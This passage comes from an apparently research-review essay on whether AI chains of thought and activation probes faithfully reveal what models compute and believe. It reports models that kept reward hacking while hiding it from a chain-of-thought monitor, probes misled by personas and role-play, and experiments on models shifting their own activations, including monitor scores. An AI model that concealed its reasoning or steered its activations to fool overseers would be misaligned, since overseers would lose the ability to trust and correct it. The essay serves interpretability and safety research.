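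This is better evidence than the planted hints because Google had a comparison. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Changing what the reader could see changed what the model wrote, as the definition requires. This was one small run, unconnected to any production model, and the two runs may have differed in other ways. But the result agrees with a deliberate experiment at OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with and without a penalty from a monitor that read its chain of thought. The penalised model kept cheating but largely stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Premise 1 doesn't depend on whether Google's model was in any sense trying to hide its shortcuts. Google cites the incident as a reason for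 its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

A model could also adapt its chain of thought to a reader without any such penalty, if it predicts who will read it and can adjust what it writes. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control their own chains of thought. The score doesn't show that the model uses this ability to influence anyone, but it removes one reason to think it couldn't.

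### How a model says it adds

Explanations can also be wrong when no reader seems to be involved. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using attribution graphs, which track how much each internal step contributes to an output. The model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum at around 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

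When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. That method works, but it isn't how the network computed the answer.

Imitation is enough to explain why the model gives the schoolbook answer. The model learned from a huge amount of text in which people explain addition by carrying the one, and from almost none in which anyone describes adding the way the network does, so the schoolbook method is the most probable continuation when the question is how someone got 95. The training that taught the model to add put no pressure on it to describe its own arithmetic correctly, and it may have no means of doing so. The answer could also be persuasion, since a rater would probably approve of the schoolbook method and might find talk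 of two parallel paths bizarre.

One could test this by asking the same question of a version of the model trained only to predict text, without feedback from raters. If that version also described carrying the one, rater feedback wouldn't be needed to explain the error. If raters with different tastes could make the answer appear or disappear, selection would be playing a part. Until someone tests this, the example is good evidence that explanations can be unfaithful, but hardly any evidence that they are selected to persuade.

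### The case for trusting the chain of thought

Some people think even the evidence of unfaithfulness is weaker than it sounds. Written before the hint experiments of 2025, the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT means chain of thought) points out that researchers mostly can't test whether written reasoning matches what the network did, because they don't know what the network did. They usually test the easier question of whether the final answer depends on anything besides the written reasoning.

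The two questions can have different answers. A model may work out an easy answer internally and then write an accurate account of how it got there. That account would fail the test because the answer doesn't depend on it. A model could also hide a message to itself in innocent-looking reasoning. That reasoning would pass the test because the answer depends entirely on it, even though it would mislead readers.

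The essay's main target is a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, who inserted errors into models' reasoning and checked whether the answers changed. Suppose someone inserts "In France, everyone speaks Italian" into a model's chain of thought and then asks what people speak in Paris. The test counts a model that answers "French" as unfaithful because it ignored the reasoning, even though its answer is true. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were less faithful by this measure, and suggested that these models may need the written steps less.

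The essay also argues that when a problem is hard enough, the chain of thought is part of the computation, and most of what the model needs to remember has to pass through it. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in a row before it produces the next token. To carry out a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models do better on hard problems when they can write out their reasoning, but without special training they don't get this benefit from writing a row of dots.

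This helps explain why the most striking examples of unfaithfulness involve easy tasks. A model that has been told the answer doesn't need to write anything to find it, and a model can add two-digit numbers without writing any steps. Neither example shows that a model could plan something long and complicated while writing about something else. But people often want to know about simple influences, such as a preference for one nationality in a loan decision, which may need no written steps.

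The argument also weakens as models do more within a single pass. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist was among those who had asked developers to report such changes, in the position paper by Korbak and colleagues. If the researchers are right, the remaining text may be as accurate as before, but it will cover less of the computation.

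The essay makes an exception that fits the Google incident well. It predicts that chains of thought will become unfaithful when training discourages models from revealing their real reasoning, and suggests that models otherwise have good reason to reason openly because it's useful to them. Google's penalty discouraged this kind of openness, and without it the mentions of hacking held steady. The defence of the chain of thought and the case for premise 1 therefore give the same conditions for distrusting it.

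### How much of premise 1 survives

Premise 1 says only that selection *partly* shapes written explanations, and this limited claim holds. It is best supported for answers that raters score but can't check. For a chain of thought, it depends on how developers trained the model, and Google's two runs show that the premise can hold for one chain of thought and not for another.

The premise that readers shape an AI's written explanations doesn't apply to a model trained only to predict the next token, because no reader judges what it writes. Its text can still pick up a slant from the advertisements and other persuasive writing it learned from.

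The argument from persuasion gives no reason to prefer activations to text that no reader has shaped, which is what the Scientist AI proposal aims to produce. There may be other reasons to prefer them. The attribution graphs gave a more accurate account of how the model added 36 and 59 than the model's own explanation did. This would have been true even if nobody had ever rated an explanation, because the graphs traced the computation, while the model's explanation repeated what people say about arithmetic.

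## What training shapes activations to do

Premise 2 is that nothing selects activations for their effect on readers. The usual objection is that activations are learned too, so if training could make a model's text misleading, perhaps it could also make its activations misleading. Whether this follows depends on how the loss reaches a layer in the middle of the network.

### How the loss reaches a middle layer

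Let *h* be an activation in a middle layer, *o* the network's output and *L* the loss. The later layers turn *h* into *o*, and the loss depends only on *o*. By the chain rule of calculus,

∂*L*/∂*h* = ∂*L*/∂*o* × ∂*o*/∂*h*

The first factor on the right is how much the loss changes when the output changes. The second is how much the output changes when the activation changes, which depends on what the later layers do with the activation. To update a weight in an earlier layer, gradient descent multiplies the product of these two factors by that weight's effect on *h*. Training therefore pushes an activation toward values that help the later layers produce a better output.

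Suppose *h* has only two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the later layers compute a score of 2*h*₁ + 0*h*₂ for the correct next token. The network gives that token a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)). If *h*₁ is 0.5, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The slope of the loss is −0.54 with respect to *h*₁ and zero with respect to *h*₂. Gradient descent therefore pushes *h*₁ up but doesn't push *h*₂ in either direction, so *h*₂ can change only as a side effect.

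Suppose a researcher probes *h*₁ and concludes "honest" whenever it is positive. If she concluded "deceptive" instead, the slopes would still be −0.54 and zero, because her rule is not part of the calculation. By the definition given earlier, gradient descent has not selected this activation to persuade her.

In a real language model, many later computations can use the same activation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how information flows from earlier tokens to later ones and from earlier layers to later ones. The prediction of the next token depends only on the last token's activation in the last layer, so all the relevant information has to reach that activation. An activation at the word "Paris" can influence predictions several paragraphs later. The gradient adds up all these influences, but each one contributes only through its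 effect on the prediction of a token.

The argument is simplest for a model trained only to predict text, because its loss doesn't include a reader's verdict. When a model is trained on a rater's judgments, the rater's tastes affect its activations only through ∂*L*/∂*o*, and this can even make the activations more informative. To flatter a user, for example, a network has to work out what the user believes, so its activations are useful for flattery only if they represent those beliefs correctly. If developers added a probe's score to the loss, the gradient at *h* would have a second term that comes directly from the reader's verdict without passing through the later layers, and premise 2 would fail.

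So the reply is right that activations are learned, but it doesn't refute premise 2. However, the calculation covers only gradient descent, not selection among finished models or by the model itself.

### Why a truth direction forms

In many models, probes can find a single direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones across a range of subjects. This may seem odd if training shapes activations only for producing output, since nobody labels the sentences in the training text as true or false.

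Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that the truth direction forms because it helps the model predict text, in which true statements tend to cluster together, as do false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat. The researchers checked for this clustering in news articles where annotators had marked whether each event really happened. About 2.1% of the event mentions were marked certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

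To see whether this pattern alone can produce a truth direction, they built an artificial world in which every subject has one correct attribute. Each training example has four tokens: two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

A network that ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of

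ρ + (1 − ρ)/|*A*|

where |*A*| is the number of possible attributes. A network that can tell whether the first pair was true knows whether to trust its memory for the second. When there are many attributes, this lowers its average loss on the last token by

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 when half the examples are true and only 0.056 when ρ = 0.99, but even the smaller saving was enough for a network to learn to distinguish true sequences from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network at ρ = 0.99 with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and it learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes and predicted them confidently even after a false first pair. A linear probe could not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches, when it suddenly became able to. At about the same time, the network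 became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair, which reduced its loss.

The network detects falsehood by averaging the vectors for the first subject and the first attribute. Training has made each subject's vector point roughly opposite to that of its correct attribute, so a true pair almost cancels out, while a false pair leaves a large remainder. The network then rescales every vector to the same length. After a true pair, this makes the signal for the second attribute strong because the vector contains little else. After a false pair, the remainder takes up much of the length, and the prediction is less certain. A linear probe can separate the two cases only after the rescaling.

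When every training example was true, a network whose parameters were all learned never developed the direction that separates true from false. The gradient argument predicts this, since making that distinction would not have improved any output.

Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Meta's Llama 3 8B gave the correct word a probability about 4.5 times higher after two true sentences than after two false ones. When the researchers pushed its activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones, the correct word became more likely, even after false sentences. They don't claim that large models use the toy network's exact mechanism, and they say other mechanisms could also produce a truth direction.

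This is good evidence for premise 2, because it explains a truth direction without appealing to a reader. But in the toy world, calling an attribute "true" only means that it usually follows its subject in the training data. A misconception that people repeat more often than its correction would count as true. The direction is useful because it helps predict what comes next, which is not always true.

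### Opposite day

The difference matters when the text so far calls for a false answer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, created this situation for Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" correct half the time. They gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. Then they trained a linear probe on these activations to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

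They summarised the probe's performance with a margin score. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

with the sum taken over all the questions. If "No" scored 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scored −2, that question would add 5 to the margin. If the scores changed places, it would subtract 5. A negative margin means that the probe is worse than useless, because on balance it rates the wrong answers as more factual.

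The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. They also added two scripted examples, including one where the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin turned negative on new questions. A probe for ethical and unethical answers flipped too, as did both probes on another company's model, Qwen3 14B.

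Gemma was mostly following the game's instruction, since its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Nobody was trying to fool the probe. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had detected something closer to "the right answer to give here" than to "the factual answer". The two are normally the same because developers train models to answer factually.

### Conversations that flip the reading

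The result could have come from a bad probe, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one on both opposite-day and ordinary questions, to find a direction that tracked the facts whether or not the model was playing the game. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about whether it was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god.

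For general questions, the new probe kept working throughout both conversations. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the margin turned negative. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way, as its accuracy in each context shows:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
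| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The consciousness questions are open to dispute because they presuppose that the model has no subjective experience. The chakras conversation is better evidence because its answers are less ambiguous.

Gemma had written neither conversation, but the probe's readings flipped in a similar way when the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed them only somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations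 were adapting to the role the model was playing, and that its underlying knowledge had probably not changed.

Burns and colleagues' label-free method, which had stayed accurate when a prompt contained wrong answers, did no better. It often performed worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation, and sometimes even on general facts.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion version, so larger models may not solve the problem. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They also read the activations after the answer had been filled in, so they couldn't check whether those activations would have caused the model to give that answer.

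*Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on a model's first answers, then applied it unchanged to the same questions after the user replied. The probe's readings moved with whichever answer the model kept. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that adding context usually widens the gap between true and false statements in the activations. Context that contradicts what a model learned in training changes the truth direction more than context that agrees with it. A wide gap late in a conversation is therefore not by itself a reason to trust the probe's reading.

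### Readings under a persona

Even a short prompt can shift the readings. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B in one sentence to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They had trained three kinds of probe on uncontroversial statements with no persona. All three classified at least 94% of new uncontroversial statements correctly, and they mostly stayed accurate under both personas.

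Results differed for controversial statements. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the ordinary linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three probes. Moral judgements shifted even more. The probes' median probability that conservative stances were acceptable rose from between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona to between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

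Even without a persona, the probes leaned toward liberal claims, as did the model's answers. Training has given the model a default perspective that remains when the persona is left out, so the reading without a persona isn't necessarily the model's real view.

More reassuringly, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that role-playing made little difference to what models represented as true, whether they were trained or only prompted to do it. They had models play Charles Darwin and other historical figures, and tested false claims that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether. They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character raised the scores of these period falsehoods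 by only 0.05, to 0.43, while truths accepted at the time scored 0.86.

Even so, under prompting, the probe scored falsehoods the character would have believed as closer to true than falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters. The disagreement is therefore about whether a persona shifts falsehoods far enough for the probe to classify them as true.

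Part of this may be due to where the researchers read the activations. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of the statement, Kozlowski and colleagues just before the model responds, and Lampinen and colleagues at the answer itself. Activations closer to the answer are probably more involved in choosing what to say, so a role should affect them more. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and statements.

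### Whether the answer depends on the reading

A probe's reading and a model's answer can change together without one causing the other. When air pressure drops, a barometer falls and a storm may follow, but smashing the barometer won't stop the storm. To find out whether a truth direction is more like the barometer or the air pressure, researchers can remove it and see whether the answer changes. The usual way is to subtract the part of each activation that lies along the direction. If *u* is a vector of length one pointing that way, the new activation is

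*h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

With *h* = (2, 1) and *u* = (1, 0), removing the component of *h* along *u* leaves (0, 1). A probe that reads only the *u* direction now gets zero for every statement, while the rest of the activation is unchanged.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3–6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also shifted toward "true", but removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%.

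Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model gives its answer, which tests whether the earlier probe was simply in the wrong place. The new probe's readings correlated closely with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but it accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. The correlations alone would have suggested that this probe had found what the model was using to decide.

Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect is real in these models but less sure of the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes. A network might also store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy has little effect. Ravfogel and colleagues did change a model's predictions by pushing its activations along a truth direction. This is compatible with Ghosh's finding, because pushing hard on a direction can change an answer even if the network normally reaches that answer another way.

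This limits what we can conclude about a probe from the gradient argument. The probe may read a pattern that later layers don't use, as Alain and Bengio's experiment with untrained layers suggested.

### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein think a language model trained only to predict text could still track the truth, because a system can do so as a means to some other goal. They therefore think it is a mistake to immediately reject the strong conclusion, that activations show what the model believes or what is true, because of how the model was trained, as some people do. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and we still have many true beliefs. Ravfogel's toy network is a small example of how a system can track the truth while being trained for something else.

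So the strong conclusion might be true of some representations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for deciding which ones. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

The first is accuracy. The representation should be right about things the model can be expected to know. This is easy to test, but passing doesn't prove much because the test has to use settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe that scores well might be detecting "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". The persona results fit this worry, since the probes of Kozlowski and colleagues did well on uncontroversial facts under every persona but diverged on controversial ones, where people would most like to know what a model believes.

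Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording the sentence shouldn't change the belief. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of facts that a well-known probe had classified with more than 80% accuracy. The probe's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. But a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent, so coherence alone can't establish that a representation is a belief.

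Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement is that the same way of reading the representation should work across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic. If a model marked truth along one direction but reversed it for some topics, we would need different rules for different topics. Gemma's reading failed a related test, because the direction's meaning for chakras was reversed after the conversation, while its meaning for general facts stayed the same.

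Finally, the model has to use the representation when deciding what to output, and Ghosh's experiment bears most directly on this requirement. The truth directions he removed accounted for only a small part of the persona's effect, so they were unlikely to represent what the model believed while playing the scholar. They might still represent what it believes in ordinary conversation.

Behaviour can also help show whether a model's beliefs have changed. Sturgeon and colleagues presented a false claim as a model's own answer and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The Llama model they had trained to answer in character defended period falsehoods only 14% of the time and reasoned from them in later questions 35% of the time. Models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples, an effect called emergent misalignment, defended false claims 56%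 of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. The probe's scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities also rose by 0.28 in those models. When the probe's scores, the replies to a challenge and the later reasoning all change together, it is more reasonable to talk about a change in belief. Yet a more thorough kind of character training made Llama defend period falsehoods 62% of the time while raising the probe's scores by only 0.12, so these measures don't always change together.

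A probe that met all four requirements would support the claim that activations show what the model believes, but the model could still be wrong. There is also a logical limit on reading truth itself. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) applies a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski to show that no probe can classify every sentence correctly. The basic idea is that a sentence amounting to "this probe classifies this sentence as false" is false if the probe classifies it as true, and true if the probe classifies it as false. Few people need a probe to classify such sentences, so this is a minor problem in practice, much smaller than the one raised by the conversations about chakras.

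### Misleading without being aimed at anyone

In an earlier post, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argued that prompting alone can't reveal what a model really thinks, because anything in the prompt may affect its response. That is a reason to examine the model's activations. But the activations also depend on the prompt, so the role that the text sets up still affects what a probe measures.

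None of this required selection for persuasiveness. The researchers didn't train the models on the probes' outputs, and nothing suggests that the models were responding to the probes. Interpreting the scores differently would not have changed the activations. These are good examples of held-out readings, and many were still wrong.

They also count against premise 3, that whatever escapes selection has no slant toward convincing readers. Kozlowski and colleagues trained some small word models on liberal texts and others on conservative texts. The texts were news, podcasts and campaign emails, and the emails were written to persuade people. They then compared how closely the two groups of models associated pairs of concepts such as "feminine" and "good". The differences resembled those between the language models' liberal and conservative personas, with an average correlation of 0.64 across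 eight models. The comparison shows that activations can take on a partisan slant even though no reader ever judged them, but it doesn't prove that the personas got their associations from this sort of text.

The weak conclusion still holds, because it is only that activations avoid one route to deception. Training that doesn't use any reader's verdict doesn't select for errors that a particular reader would miss. A reader can look for a probe's errors by testing it in many contexts where she knows the answers, as Lampinen and colleagues did with opposite day. The errors won't become harder for her tests to find unless she starts using the results to change the model.

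It is risky to treat a model's text and its activations as independent evidence, because both may be wrong about the same questions. Suppose the text is wrong about one question in five and a probe reading the activations is wrong about one in ten. Both would be wrong about one question in 50 if their errors were independent, but about one in ten if the probe failed only where the text did. In the second case, agreement between them is much weaker evidence than it seems. In the chakras conversation, Gemma gave the wrong answer to every question on the topic, and on balance the probe rated the wrong answers as more factual.

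## Whether a model can set its own activations on purpose

Even if training never selected activations for their effect on a reader, a model might change them while it runs, as a person can think about something else when asked. Every model does this in a trivial sense, because its weights and input determine its activations. The opposite-day experiment showed how much one instruction can change them. Premise 2 depends on whether a model can change a particular activation because someone asked it to or because it has a reason to.

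A model might be able to report what is in an activation, change it on instruction, or change it because of what a reader will probably conclude from it. These are separate abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee having another. People can report a headache without being able to stop it, and can slow their heartbeat by breathing slowly without knowing how fast it beats. Only the third ability would make activations selected to persuade, and that selection would happen through the model's prediction of the reader's verdict rather than through reward or choice among models.

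### Reporting an injected concept

To check a model's report about an activation, an experimenter has to know what the activation contains. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by putting something there himself, a technique he calls concept injection. He gave Anthropic's Claude models a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. This left a vector *v* for the concept of dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and changed its activations at one layer while it answered:

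new activation = old activation + (strength × *v*)

If the old activation is (1, 2), *v* is (0.5, −1) and the strength is 2, the new activation is (2, 0).

A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Otherwise it could have worked out the concept by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, the most capable model in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they hadn't simply made it agreeable.

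In these trials, though, the injection was the only unusual thing, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would have answered the detection question just as well. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added trials that used the prompt to push the model toward a concept, without changing its activations directly. Four models with publicly available weights often reported an injection in these trials, even when the instructions explained the difference. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that such models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept, and that they tend to guess common, concrete words.

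Other results suggest that models detect more than this. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied in its text that concepts had been injected, although its activations showed clear signs of detecting them. Those signs weakened in the last layers. When the prompt explained how AI introspection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's information about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would take log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model had some information about the concept but far from enough to identify it reliably.

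Training beyond text prediction also seems to matter. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detected injections at moderate rates with no false positives across a range of prompts, and did best when answering as the assistant that this training produces. In Lindsey's tests, none of the models trained only to predict text identified injections correctly more often than it raised false alarms.

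In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research in December and reran its experiments on many models. He also examined the relationship between accurate reports and models' habit of denying that they have mental states, and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of what looks like introspection. He considers the question open because outsiders can't directly examine the most promising models, which belong to the leading companies. But he thinks researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different.

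All of this is about reporting activations. A model that couldn't report them might still be able to change them, and Lindsey says the two abilities probably involve very different mechanisms.

### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

Lindsey also tested whether models can change their activations on instruction. He asked them to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence aligned with the vector for that word.

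Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most models, the word stayed above the baseline even after the instruction not to think about it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the text.

The models were responding to the instruction as well as to the word "aquariums" in the prompt. Prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" contain the same word but produced a much smaller difference, or none. Telling the models that they would be rewarded if they thought about aquariums worked about as well as telling them to do it. The reward gave them a reason of sorts, but the prompt still named the thing to think about, and the task didn't require them to predict a reader's verdict.

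Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, extended the copying test to 25 models with publicly available weights, using 50 sentences and ten concepts. Their main measure is

*d*′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

where the averages are of how far the activations extend along the concept's direction. If they average 10 with no instruction, with a standard deviation of 2, and 30 with it, *d*′ is 10. The researchers also asked models to think about a concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4, in only one part of the sentence, or at only one layer. Results for four of the models show how much they differ:

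| Model | Think about it | Don't think about it | Intensity in the right order | Right part of the sentence | Right layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 4.82 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.55 | −0.03 | 0.95 | 2.75 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 2.32 | −0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.18 | −0.002 |

The intensity column gives a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering, and the other columns give *d*′ or a closely related measure. For "don't think about it", a positive number means the model pushed the concept below the level it has when no instruction is given. Most models only brought it down to about that level.

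A *d*′ of 14 is so large partly because activations for an unrelated sentence normally vary little along the direction for, say, bread. It doesn't mean that bread dominates the activation. The small values in the first two columns are also better than a typical layer would give, since each is the best result from any layer.

Control was strongest in the later half of the network and on punctuation and words like "the", perhaps because the network has fewer other things to represent there. Gemma 3 27B could represent a named concept even while factoring polynomials, though the effect became uncertain on the hardest problems, of which the model got only 11% right. Representing the concept didn't make its answers less accurate.

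As far as Kowalski and colleagues know, nobody had trained these models to control their activations. Yet in two models whose training they could follow, the overall control score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 by the end. More capable models didn't reliably have more control. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, and in most families, newer models scored lower than older ones. The concepts were simple things like bread, and control over something like deception could be quite different.

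### Working out what to change from scores

Naming the concept makes the task much easier. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, in which models had to work out from examples what to change. They took sentences about moral and immoral acts, chose a direction in the model's activations, and labelled each sentence 1 if its activations were above the median along that direction and 0 if they were below. After seeing up to 256 labelled examples, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would get a given label, or shift its activations toward a given label while processing a randomly chosen sentence.

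One direction was the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The researchers tested Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 7 billion. They measured control by Cohen's *d*, the gap between the average activation when the target was 1 and when it was 0, divided by the typical spread within each group. Averages of 3 and 1 with a spread of 4 would give *d* = 0.5.

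Models were best at reporting and shifting their activations along the moral direction, and did better with high-ranked components than low-ranked ones. Control was much weaker when the researchers supplied the sentence. To measure its precision, they divided the effect on the intended direction by the average effect across all the components. This ratio averaged above 1 for the components they tested up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. They therefore estimate that the controllable part of the activations has between 32 and 128 dimensions. Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. The estimate is rough because it depends on a handful of components and assumes that control falls off steadily down the ranking.

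But a model might do well here without access to its activations. If all the sentences labelled 1 describe something immoral, it can predict the next label, or write another immoral sentence, from the text alone. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction, so that the direction no longer matched the sentences' meaning, prediction accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. For the first principal component, simple classifiers given only the network's input vectors did at least as well as the model.

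Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require introspection to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This doesn't meet their definition, because an outsider could read the sentences. The shuffled labels don't prove that models have no access to their activations, since models might have access only to directions that mean something.

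Lindsey raises a similar objection to the control results, including those for sentences the model didn't write. A model preparing to write something immoral may already have the matching activations when the researchers substitute their own sentence. He admits his aquarium test has a milder version of this problem.

### Control with and without a choice of words

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, designed a test to distinguish changing activations directly from changing them through word choice. They told a model to raise or lower a score calculated from its activations, and showed it the new score after each sentence. They used 42 kinds of score, most of them hard to guess from the text, and scaled each so that the middle 98% of scores on a reference set of sentences spanned 100 points. In control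 sessions, they showed the model random scores.

When models wrote their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its scores by 24 points in 20 turns and Qwen 3.5 27B by 11, while three other models barely moved theirs. The researchers then had each model write sentences for the others to process, and fitted

effect ≈ *m* + (skill of the writer) + (responsiveness of the model being scored)

where *m* is the average effect. If *m* is 5, a model's skill is 10 and its responsiveness is 2, it should move its own scores by 17 points, and only movement beyond that would suggest that it chose its words using special access to its activations. No model moved its own scores significantly more than predicted. Gemma and Qwen were good at finding sentences that changed the scores, whoever's activations determined them.

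In another experiment, the researchers supplied the same sentence at every turn, so only the displayed scores could make a difference. Seven of ten models showed no control. In Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the scores under "raise" and "lower" ended up at most 2 points apart. Explaining how the score worked rarely helped. The effects were also small and rare when the scores came from safety monitors.

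These results don't match the ranking from the copying test. Qwen 3.5 9B and Olmo 3.1 32B were among the best at copying but showed no control here, while Qwen 3.6 27B showed some control despite ranking near the bottom at copying. Representing a named concept is apparently a different skill from learning through feedback how to move an unnamed score.

The fixed-sentence experiment also comes closest to testing whether a model can change its activations because of a reader's likely verdict. The score stands in for the verdict, and in three models the activations responded to it very slightly. But the models were told to move the score and saw the result after every turn. None of these experiments shows a model changing its activations on its own initiative, or for a reader whose verdict it has to predict.

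Models control their words much better than their activations. The models in Baldelli and colleagues' experiment rarely broke a rule that each sentence must have 10 to 20 words, whereas none of Kowalski and colleagues' 25 models could confine a concept to a chosen layer. One would expect this from how models learn. Training scores the words directly, and a model can read back each word it has written. Its input usually doesn't include the values of its activations, and a later layer can't change an earlier layer's activations for the same token.

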